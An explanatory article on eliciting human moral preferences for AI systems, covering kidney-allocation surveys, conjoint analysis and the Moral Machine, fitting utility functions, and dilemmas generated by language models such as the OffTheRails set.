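# Eliciting human ethical preferences for AI systems through automatically generated questionnaires

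## What is being asked, and why let a machine write the questions?

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers or values by asking them questions and interpreting the answers. Economists, psychologists and market researchers use it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up because some of their systems make, or advise on, decisions that help one person at another's expense. The developers want those decisions to reflect more than their own opinions. There are usually far too many possible questions for anyone to write by hand, so software assembles, writes or selects them.

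Kidney allocation is a standard example. Two patients need a transplant, but only one kidney is available. Either patient would gain 25 years of life from it. Patient A has three elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work ten hours a week afterwards. Patient B has no elderly dependents, has waited one year and could work thirty hours a week. Which patient should get the kidney? This pair comes from a survey by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked participants sixty such questions in each of up to ten sessions.

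The survey's patients are fictional, but software ranks real patients for kidney transplants. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). When a kidney becomes available, an automated system lists possible matches in order of priority, and hospitals accept or decline the offer in that order.

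### Why developers ask people at all

Any ranking of transplant candidates depends on someone's value judgements, whether or not anyone consults the public. Someone has to decide, for example, how much a year of waiting should count relative to a year of expected survival. Medical records supply both quantities but not their relative weight, and leaving a feature out gives it a weight of zero. The people who make these choices don't always recognise them as moral choices. In 2023 the US transplant network ordered hospitals' transplant programs to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom a race-based equation had put at a disadvantage. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) covers a study that linked the correction to higher transplant rates among Black patients.

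The same network, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), has tried to make the judgement explicit. Its current kidney rules sort patients into classes with hard boundaries. Under a proposed replacement, "continuous distribution", each patient would get a single score based on ten attributes, such as medical urgency, waiting time and distance from the donor hospital. To help set the weights, the network invited people to compare patient profiles two at a time and rate how much more one should count than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part. Medical urgency ranked highest and closeness to the donor hospital lowest. About 65% of participants worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% came from the general public or other groups. Larkin warned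 the committee not to read the result as a public opinion survey.

The network's kidney committee used the answers to choose a first set of weights, according to Temple's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then searched by computer for weights that would better meet the committee's list of objectives, which included keeping a high priority for children and reducing the distance that kidneys travel. Optimisation therefore moved the value judgement from the weights to the objectives. The score is not in force. In 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network paused work on it until the network had dealt with organs going to patients out of their ranked order (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025).

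These are reasons to ask openly, and to ask more people than the few who would otherwise decide. Whether the system should have to follow the answers is a separate and disputed question.

### Tastes, moral preferences, values and principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Many preferences in this sense have nothing to do with ethics. A patient's preference for dialysis in the morning rather than the evening, for example, is a taste that mainly concerns the patient.

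A moral preference is a judgement about which of several actions ought to be taken when others stand to be harmed or helped, such as "Patient A ought to get the kidney." Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, add that people mean such judgements to be impartial, whereas in a self-interested choice they pick whatever is best for themselves. They also note that a moral preference ranks actions, while decision theory normally defines preferences over outcomes.

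A value is broader than either and lasts longer. One example is benevolence, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's term for concern for the welfare of the people one is close to. His *Basic Human Values* follows a tradition that sees values as criteria for evaluating actions, people and events. A principle is a general rule for acting, such as "when two patients would gain equally, the one who has waited longer goes first". Someone can care about fairness without having settled on that rule, and can accept the rule but still hesitate over Patients A and B once they consider the dependents.

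Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. The designers of the European Social Survey (2023) complained that survey researchers define values as deep, abstract motivations and then measure them with questions about attitudes to religion, politics or work. People can also hold the same opinion for different reasons, only some of them moral. In *Attitude Moralization*, Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) use the example of abortion in the United States. Some people have a strong but non-moral preference for a backstop against unwanted pregnancy, some take their position from their faith community without personal moral investment, and others hold theirs as a moral conviction. If they all tick "legal", the questionnaire records the same answer. Wording helps a little. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney rather than who the participant would give it to.

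A stated preference is one that a person reports in answer to a question, while a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's conduct. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario that shows the difference. The ticket machine at a post office breaks down as you are leaving, a disorderly queue forms, and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. If you are asked whether you would stop and help, answering "yes" states a preference, but only your conduct on the day would reveal one. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without any reference to what goes on in the mind, though most economists have not followed him that far.

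For many of these decisions, researchers have little behavior to observe. Almost nobody ever allocates a kidney, so researchers have to work with stated preferences, which can be inconsistent. On controversial pairs, participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time.

### The main question formats

Agreement scales are the quickest. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, each item describes a person, for instance "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and respondents mark how similar they are to her, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". According to Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), most people finish the 21-item version in two to five minutes. The ratings show how important each value is in absolute terms, and researchers can compare them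 to work out priorities. But respondents can rate everything highly, and they do tend to use the positive side of the scale more, which is why Schwartz put more response options there. The items also leave out context on purpose, because he thinks of values as holding across situations. They can therefore show that someone cares about both equality and achievement, but not what that person would do when the two conflict in deciding who gets a kidney. Donati and colleagues also object that terms such as "benevolence" already sound like praise, so respondents are judging the word as well as themselves.

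Short scenarios put the context back. In another of the thirteen in the questionnaire that Donati and colleagues build on, there is ripe fruit in a private park, the gate is open and nobody is about. Respondents answer yes or no to whether they would go in and take some, and can then justify the choice by scoring four considerations from 1 to 5. Their answers show a decision in a recognisable setting, but it is much harder to tell which detail produced it, because the open gate, the absence of witnesses and the private ownership all appear together. Loaded wording can also influence the answer, and Donati and colleagues concede that phrases such as "messy line" in the post office item are biased.

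A pairwise comparison, such as the choice between Patients A and B, lets the designer control exactly what differs between the options and makes the respondent give something up. It is therefore the usual format in research on AI, including the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. But a choice alone doesn't show how strongly the respondent favours A, or why, and it doesn't let respondents say they would rather toss a coin. The OPTN exercise captured some of the strength of preference with its 1-to-9 scale.

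In a ranking question, the respondent orders several options at once: "Put these in order of priority: a child, a past kidney donor, a patient who has waited twelve years, a patient who can no longer have dialysis." One ordering of eight attributes implies an answer to all 28 pairs, provided the respondent's preferences are consistent. But a ranking shows only relative importance, as Schwartz points out. The top two items may be almost equally important or very far apart, and the respondent may think the last item irrelevant or only a little less pressing.

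Q-sorting is ranking with more items and a fixed number of places at each rank. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. A card in such a sort might read "People should keep their promises even when it costs them." The middle column held 28 statements, but the highest and lowest held exactly eight each, so a participant who agreed with a hundred statements could still put only eight in the top column. The researchers also asked participants for a sentence or two on each of the sixteen statements in those two columns. Q-sorting shows how a person orders many values against each other, which item-by-item ratings can miss. It does not show whether the person accepts the statements, since they may agree with a statement in the lowest column but care about it less than the others.

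Those sentences are answers to an open question, the format that best exposes faults in the others. In the OPTN exercise, which collected comments alongside ratings, one participant objected to weighing a child against an adult with excellent expected survival, because a child would by default be expected to live longer. If that is right, the item was badly built, and ratings from 1 to 9 would not have revealed the fault, however many were collected. Another participant wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had contributed to the medical emergency, a feature the designers had not included. Free text is difficult to turn into weights, though, because it is slow to analyse and two people's comments may not address the same point.

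Games depart further from the questionnaire. Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Serious games for ethical preference elicitation*, built one because they considered ethical preferences latent and abstract, and thought a game would draw them out more engagingly than simple dilemmas. In a study by De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, participants played themselves in a realistic setting while a game master described events and the consequences of their choices. The researchers recorded the players' decisions and the reasons they gave each other, had a version of ChatGPT write a narrative moral profile of each player, and compared its predictions with the player's answers to new dilemmas. A game can show how someone's priorities shift as a situation develops, including priorities the person could not have put into words beforehand. But it takes far longer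 than a survey, and players who take different paths do not face the same choices. The profile also depends on who or what interprets the session, and choices in a game still have no real consequences.

### From answers to a decision

Whatever the format, getting from a question to an AI system's behaviour takes five steps.

1. Generate the items. A person or a program turns a list of features, or a topic, into questions.
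2. Ask them, of some particular group of people, in some particular order and wording.
3. Fit a model of the respondent that reproduces the answers given and predicts answers to questions nobody asked.
4. Combine respondents who disagree into one ranking, rule or decision.
5. Apply the result, for instance as weights in a score or as material for training an AI model.

The third step usually relies on a utility function, a rule that gives each option a score. In the notation of Keswani and colleagues, a respondent prefers patient x to patient x′ exactly when u(x) > u(x′). The simplest version adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight:

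u = a × (years gained) + b × (years waiting) + c × (elderly dependents) + d × (weekly work hours)

Take the two patients from the start of this section. Both would gain 25 years, so the first term cancels. Patient A has waited four years longer and has three more dependents, and Patient B could work twenty hours more. Choosing A therefore tells the researcher that 4b + 3c is greater than 20d, and that is all it says. The next answer adds another inequality, and after enough of them only a narrow range of weights remains possible. (Real respondents contradict themselves now and then, so in practice the fitting has to tolerate some error.)

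The utility function describes what a person chooses, whatever the reason. It does not imply the utilitarian doctrine that one should maximise total welfare, though the word "utility" misleads some readers into thinking so. For example, if a respondent wants patients with a criminal record to go to the back of the queue, their utility function has a negative weight on past crimes.

### Why automate, and three meanings of "automatically generated"

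Suppose a designer describes patients by five features and gives each feature five possible levels. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible patients, and 3,125 × 3,124 ÷ 2 = 4,881,250 possible pairs. A sixth five-level feature would raise the number of pairs to about 122 million. These sizes are realistic. In the second of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, the five features had five, four, four, six and six levels, which allows 2,880 patients and about 4.1 million pairs. Their participants took roughly eight seconds per pair. At that rate, one person would need more than a year to answer every pair without a break.

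Nobody has to answer all 4.9 million questions, because the fitted model predicts the remaining answers. An additive model of five features with five levels each has only twenty unknown numbers, four per feature, which measure how much better or worse each level is than the lowest one. A few dozen good questions might be enough to estimate these numbers reasonably well, if the respondent really does add up features in this way. The difficulty is finding those questions among the 4.9 million. A researcher could write sixty by hand, but they would tend to reflect the researcher's hunches about which conflicts matter. Everyone would also get the same sixty, even people whose early answers had already made half of them pointless.

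"Automatically generated" has three meanings in this literature, and they answer different parts of the difficulty.

Software can assemble questions from a list of features and their levels. The designer writes the list, and a program randomly picks a level of each feature for each of two patients. In each session of Boerstler and colleagues' second study, 46 of the 60 questions were generated this way. Two more were attention checks. The other twelve were six pairs of patients, each shown twice, which the researchers wrote by hand, intending three to be easy and three to divide people. Generating questions this way takes little work, and the designer can count all the possible questions. But the questions can never include a consideration that is missing from the list, and a random draw will sometimes produce an odd patient, such as one who would gain no years of life from the transplant.

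A language model can write the questions. The designer gives it an instruction, such as to write a scenario in which one patient has the greater need and another has the better past conduct, and the model returns finished prose. De Ninno and colleagues mention interview questions among the materials that software engineers already produce this way. The model can include circumstances that nobody thought to list, such as a patient who has offered to give up a place in the queue. Its choice of words can also slant a scenario, and no one can check every possible question in advance because the set has no definite boundary.

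Software can also make the questionnaire adaptive by choosing each question based on earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues describe this as a loop: present a comparison, record the response, refit the model to all the responses so far, and use it to pick the next comparison. If the first ten answers show that a respondent gives no weight to work hours, the program can stop asking about them and use the remaining questions to weigh waiting time against years gained. These questions are "generated" only in a loose sense, since the software may just be selecting them from an existing pool.

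A questionnaire can be automatic in more than one of these ways. For example, a program may assemble millions of pairs from a list of features and then choose which ones to ask based on earlier answers, or a language model may write the next question as a follow-up to the respondent's last answer.

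## How can dilemmas be assembled from lists of features?

Market researchers have assembled questions from lists of features since the 1970s, using a method called conjoint analysis. A car dealer, for example, can show buyers pairs of imaginary cars that differ in brand, size, colour and price, and infer from their choices how much each feature matters to them (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *ConjointNet*, 2025). With patients or pedestrians in place of cars, the same procedure produces moral dilemmas.

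### Building the survey

The designer lists features and their possible levels, and a program combines them at random into pairs of patients. Boerstler and colleagues' kidney survey used this method for most of its questions. The program discards combinations the designer has ruled out, such as a patient of ninety who would gain forty years of life. It stores each respondent's choice with the levels of both patients, then draws the next pair.

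The usual summary of the results is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one feature moves from one level to another, averaged over everything else that varies in the survey. Suppose respondents chose 58% of the patients who had two dependents and 44% of those who had none. If Y is 1 when a respondent chooses a patient and 0 otherwise, then

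AMCE = E[Y | two dependents] − E[Y | no dependents] = 0.58 − 0.44 = 0.14.

Researchers can read this number causally because the features are drawn at random. On a real waiting list, patients with dependents may also be younger and healthier, so a doctor who seemed to favour them might really be favouring younger patients. In the survey, patients with two dependents have the same mix of ages and waiting times as patients with none, and they compete against the same mix of rivals, so apart from chance, only the dependents can explain the 14 points. The calculation also needs no theory of how people mentally combine features. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it on this point with methods that assume a utility function from the start.

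It does assume that a respondent's answer to a pair doesn't depend on which pairs came before it or on which patient appears on the left. Researchers can check both assumptions by comparing answers to early and late questions, and choices of the left and right patient. Another problem is that the AMCE averages over people. If half the respondents always favour the older patient and half always favour the younger, the AMCE for age is zero, as it would be if nobody cared about age.

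### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. It shows users a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills one group, and if it swerves, it kills another. Users answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, in ten languages.

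The generator had twenty characters, among them a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. It produced dilemmas in sessions of thirteen. Twelve of these tested species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each feature. For an age dilemma, the program picked a group size from one to five and drew that many matched pairs, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. The younger member of each pair went to one side and the older member to the other, so both sides had the same mix of genders. For a number dilemma, it built two identical groups and added extra characters to one of them. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random.

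The program also varied three features of the situation in each of the twelve dilemmas, making nine features in all. It decided which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the conflict was between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing on green, on red or at a crossing with no signal. The six character features allow 1,421,927 distinct line-ups, and the situational ones multiply these by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, which gives about 26 million dilemmas. Number dilemmas account for 82% of the line-ups, while age dilemmas account for only 461. Users would hardly ever have seen an age dilemma if the program had drawn from the whole pool, so it drew two dilemmas for each character feature.

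Respondents' preferences, from strongest to weakest, were to spare:

1. humans over pets
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers
5. people of higher status over people of lower status (in the analysis, executives over a homeless person)
6. the fit over the large
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. whoever survives if the car stays on course.

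The AMCE for age was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47. Awad and colleagues regard the first three preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, though the third clashes with the guidelines of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. It is harder to imagine anyone defending some of the smaller results as policy, such as respondents sparing the criminal less often than the dog.

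Preferences differed only slightly between groups of respondents. Among the 492,921 users who filled in a survey about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed when users were grouped by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but the preference was weaker among men.

Countries differed more. The researchers described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine AMCEs, and an algorithm grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America together with France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern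 one, and the preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern countries also put less weight on sparing humans over pets, and more on sparing women and the fit. All three clusters favoured lawful pedestrians to about the same degree.

Some of this variation correlates with facts about the countries. Respondents in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, and those in more unequal countries more strongly favoured executives over homeless people. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its Moral Machine answers differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the data are sound even though users selected themselves. The correlations are reasonable evidence that the answers were not noise, but they don't make the users representative.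 About 70% of users were men, mostly college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted their American respondents to match the census, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much.

### What incomplete randomisation does to the numbers

Zhang and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine did not follow the fully randomised design that conjoint analysis requires. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement and explain why. Passengers cannot jaywalk, so the generator never gave them a legal status. Comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would therefore have mixed the effect of legal status with the effect of being a passenger or a pedestrian, so the researchers compared the two groups only in dilemmas without a signal. The generator also showed crossings without a signal more often than other crossings, which the researchers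 corrected by reweighting.

A third restriction was that, until late in the project, an age dilemma always set younger characters against older ones, and a gender dilemma always set women against men. A fully random survey would also have set young against young. In those dilemmas age cannot favor either side, so each side survives half the time. If they made up half the data, the survival rate of young groups would fall from about 75% to about 62%, that of old groups would rise from 25% to 38%, and the AMCE for age would drop from 0.49 to about 0.25. Awad and colleagues expected that including such dilemmas would halve the effects of all the character features except number, and increase those of legality, passengers versus pedestrians and staying on course. They left such dilemmas out of the main results because including them would have made the comparison between the nine features unfair.

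The randomisation still supports the claim that age changed people's answers. But the size of each effect depends on which dilemmas the designers chose to show, so an engineer could not simply copy the nine AMCEs into a car as weights. In the completely random dilemmas, for example, replacing a lone adult with a cat lowered the chance of survival by only 0.16, although species was the strongest of the nine features. This is probably because the lone character often faced a larger group and would not have been spared anyway.

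### Forced choices and equal treatment

Users had to choose who should die in every Moral Machine dilemma, so those who thought that cars should ignore age and gender could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people from the United States and Britain. They asked how cars should be programmed, one feature at a time. Half the participants had two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. When there were only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available.

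The third option had an obvious advantage because it alone did not mention killing. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that looked only at features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also looked at age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white victims. The answers might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

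In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues observed that the new wording had cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points in half the questions. They also argued that users who wanted cars to ignore age could ignore it themselves, since every dilemma differed in at least one other respect, and that age would have ranked last if millions had done so.

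Their best evidence came from previously unpublished data. After the thirteen dilemmas, users could set a slider for each of the nine features, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. The settings still clearly favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and the law-abiding. For gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers and staying on course, the most common setting was equal treatment, which fits the small AMCEs. Social status was the exception, since people favoured executives in the dilemmas but then put the slider in the middle.

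Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have biased some users toward that position. Even so, the two teams agree about status and largely about gender. They disagree about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment and the slider users did not. Both results could be accurate, because a person may want a rule that forbids cars to sort people by age and still choose the child when told that either a child or a pensioner must die. Designers who want to know which rule people prefer therefore have to ask about it directly.

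This matters because other researchers now compare AI models against the nine AMCEs. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave each of 75 language model configurations up to 10,000 generated dilemmas and measured how far their AMCEs were from the human ones. The distance shrank by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. On that measure, a model that is indifferent to status scores better if it starts to favour executives over homeless people, even though the Moral Machine's own users rejected that preference when they could state their views directly.

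### From choices to a utility function

An AMCE measures how a feature changed choices on average, but it does not predict which of two particular patients a respondent would choose. Researchers fit a utility function to do that. For example, a respondent might give 0.1 points for each life-year gained and 0.4 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has two.

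u(A) = 0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.0

u(B) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8

A scores higher, but only just, and real people waver over close cases. Researchers usually allow for this with the logistic rule, which turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 0.55

So the model predicts A 55% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a lead of 3 points would give 95%.

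In practice the researcher sees the choices and has to infer the weights from them. Suppose that 100 respondents with the same values compare two patients who differ only in that one would gain ten more years, and 73 choose that patient. The logistic rule turns 73% into a score difference of ln(73/27) ≈ 1.0, so each year adds about 0.1 to the score. If 55 of them choose A, who would gain ten more years, over B, who has two more dependents, the score difference is about 0.2. The two dependents therefore add about 0.8, or 0.4 each. With thousands of different pairs, no weights fit every answer exactly, so a computer searches for the weights that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

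The ratio of the weights represents the moral trade-off, which here is that one dependent counts as much as four life-years. The overall size of the weights measures how consistent the respondent's choices are. If both weights doubled, the respondent's ranking of patients would stay the same, but the chance of choosing A would rise from 55% to 60%.

Researchers have fitted functions of this kind to the Moral Machine's data, and one group built a voting system from them. Zhang and colleagues used about 15 million pedestrian-versus-pedestrian dilemmas from that data to test how well an additive score predicts choices it was not fitted to. The score predicted 71.9% of these choices correctly, compared with 78.9% for a neural network that could also pick up combinations of features.

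### Do people add up features?

An additive score implies that enough of one feature can always make up for a lack of another. Some people do not think this way. A respondent might use dependents only as a tie-breaker, when two patients' gains are within five years of each other. She chooses a patient who would gain 16 years and has one dependent over a patient who would gain 20 and has none. If a is the weight of a life-year and c the weight of a dependent, c must be greater than 4a. She also chooses a patient who would gain 20 years and has no dependents over one who would gain 10 and has six, because the gap is more than five years. That requires 10a to be greater than 6c, so c must be less than 1.7a. No weights satisfy both conditions, even though she followed a clear rule consistently.

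In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out what rules they would use to allocate kidneys. Participants said which features of patients mattered, then chose between pairs of patients and explained why. Some did roughly what the additive model assumes and gave patients points for favourable features. Others cut the list to a few features before deciding. Ten applied thresholds or valued a feature non-linearly in some other way. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted to know more about the patients.

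Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models with fixed preferences do not accurately describe how people make these decisions. They also argue that matching people's verdicts is not enough, because a system that reaches them by a different process cannot give the justification people expect of a moral decision and may go wrong in cases its designers never tested.

The objection about thresholds within one feature is easy to address, because Zhang and colleagues' formula for the additive model gives every level of a feature its own weight. The first four years of waiting can add nothing to the score, for example, while the fifth adds a lot. The tie-breaker is harder to model because it links two features. Designers can add a term for a combination, but they have to think of it first, and the Moral Machine's features allow more than 11,000 three-way combinations. A neural network can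 find combinations by itself, but its score is hard to inspect.

The network's seven-point advantage is also weak evidence about how any individual reasons. Zhang and colleagues pooled everybody's answers, and if people each add up features but weight them differently, their pooled answers will not generally look like those of one person adding up features. The interviews are more direct evidence, but they covered only 20 people, whose explanations may be tidier than their actual thinking. An additive score may be good enough for predicting most choices. But a different model would not help with the four people who changed their minds, because they did not have one fixed set of preferences to find.

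### Who picks the features?

All these methods start from a list of features that somebody wrote. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Moral Machine for giving no scientific basis for its list, and for using features that can stand for several reasons at once. For example, an AMCE for age cannot show whether respondents spared children because a child is less able to get out of the way or because a child has had less of life, an idea known in medical ethics as "fair innings".

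Gros and colleagues therefore drew up a list of reasons, mostly from medical ethics, and asked 100 people on a university campus how relevant each was to an automated vehicle's decision. Participants read pairs of scenarios. In one pair, an empty car approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing, once with a high risk of serious harm and once in ordinary driving. After each scenario, participants rated every item from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (completely relevant), explained their ratings and could add items of their own. Gros and colleagues report each item's highest average rating among the scenarios designed to test it.

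| Consideration | Life-or-death scenarios | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility of the person at risk | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
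| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Social status came last in both columns, which matches the results from the Moral Machine's sliders but not from its dilemmas. Damage to the car hardly mattered when lives were at stake but came second in ordinary driving, so one fixed set of weights would be wrong for one situation or the other. About half the participants thought the list was incomplete. Their suggestions led Gros and colleagues to add environmental harm and energy efficiency, neither of which has an equivalent in medical ethics. All the participants were between 18 and 34, so a different group might have suggested different features.

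In a follow-up, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used a conjoint survey to make people trade six considerations against each other: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings, legality and environmental harm. Although people had been asked about the list, the designers still had a say in which considerations were used. Perceived vulnerability came third in both columns of the earlier ratings but is not among the six.

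Each of 89 participants, mostly Dutch students, answered 24 questions. Software selected combinations of features to estimate the weights precisely, which takes fewer questions than selecting combinations at random. The designers also constrained the combinations. People in a pilot had found it implausible that a fatal accident would cause little distress, so life-or-death options always included at least moderate distress.

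In life-or-death cases, the fitted weights were 0.455 for a severe injury and −0.697 for a death. Under the logistic rule, this difference of 1.15 means that participants would choose the injury over the death about 76% of the time if the options were otherwise equal. The remaining 24% seems high, and the model as a whole predicted 63.8% of choices correctly. Participants could also decline both options, but they seldom did. This does not answer Bigman and Gray's objection, because declining meant that the car would take no action, and participants who wanted the car to ignore people's ages still had no way to say so.

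Gros and colleagues apply a rule before using the weights. If one option risks at most a minor injury and the other risks a serious injury or death, the car chooses the first. It uses the weights only when both options fall in the same class. They based the rule on how the ten participants in the pilot behaved. The main experiment could not test the rule because none of its questions compared a minor injury with a death.

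## How do language models write questions about values?

A list of features is good at describing the people a decision affects, such as their ages, how long they have waited, and how many others depend on them. It is much worse at describing how a harm comes about, which also matters to people. Someone may accept a policy that will foreseeably hurt a few people but still object to hurting the same people in order to make the policy work. Showing that difference requires a short story, and until recently people had to write each one by hand.

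Researchers either fix the structure of a dilemma in advance and have a language model fill in the details, or let the model question the respondent directly and write each question as the conversation goes along.

### Filling in a template

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) filled in a template to produce 400 dilemmas, called OffTheRails. They started from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what causes what. In every dilemma, an action leads to something good and something bad, and the graph has three features that can each be set in one of two ways.

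- **Means or side effect.** A surgeon who cuts through healthy muscle to reach a tumour harms the patient as a means. A doctor whose drug cures an infection but causes nausea harms the patient as a side effect. In the graph, the first is a chain from action to harm to benefit, and in the second the action causes the harm and the benefit separately.
- **Avoidable or unavoidable.** The harm either depends on what the main character does or would happen anyway because of some outside cause.
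- **Act or omission.** The main character either does the harmful thing or fails to stop somebody else from doing it.

Three switches with two settings each give eight versions of a story. The researchers wrote them with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 first invented the parts of each story: a character with a job, an action, a benefit, a harm and some other possible causes of the harm. It then wrote the sentences that set the second and third switches, and a program combined the sentences for each version. The 50 scenarios, with eight versions each, gave 400 items.

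In one scenario, an architect called Noor has the chance to renovate a city park. The work will improve the facilities, and as a means to that end it will deprive residents of a place they love for a while. The next sentence depends on the second switch:

- *Avoidable:* if Noor leaves the park alone, the residents will keep it.
- *Unavoidable:* if Noor leaves the park alone, the residents will lose it anyway, because the city has ordered construction there.

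Both versions end with Noor renovating the park. Since everything else stays the same, any difference in people's judgements must come from that one sentence. In the omission versions, a colleague of Noor's has the chance to renovate the park, and Noor does not prevent it.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a means version and a side-effect version in the same response, it did not reliably keep them apart. They then requested each version separately and had a person supervise this stage. Each version yielded four items without further supervision, so a person had to look at about 100 pieces of text instead of 400.

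The Noor story suggests that the problem partly remained. Builders may need to close the park, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities. The phrase "as a means to" labels the harm as a means, but a careful reader could still see it as a side effect.

### Did the switches change people's judgements?

The researchers ran two experiments with ten of the scenarios. The first tested whether GPT-4 had varied the severity of the harms and benefits as instructed. Large differences in severity between stories could hide the effect of the switches, so GPT-4 had written a mild and a severe version of each scenario, with a correspondingly larger benefit in the severe one. Eighty participants rated the harms and benefits one at a time on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. They rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones, and large benefits 0.69 points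 better than small ones. GPT-4 had therefore followed the instruction, at least on average.

The second experiment used only the mild stories. Each of 100 participants read 16 and rated how permissible the character's behaviour was and whether the character had intended the bad outcome. This gave 20 ratings for each of 80 items. The table shows how the ratings differed between the two settings of each switch, with 95% credible intervals (the range that probably contains the true difference) in brackets.

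| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means, compared with side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable, compared with unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act, compared with omission | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

The first two switches worked as predicted. Participants were more critical when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable, and more likely to think the character had intended it. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern when they rated the stories. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect for the third switch, although the interval for permissibility excludes zero. Taken at face value, that interval means participants found it slightly more acceptable to cause the harm than to let a colleague cause it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

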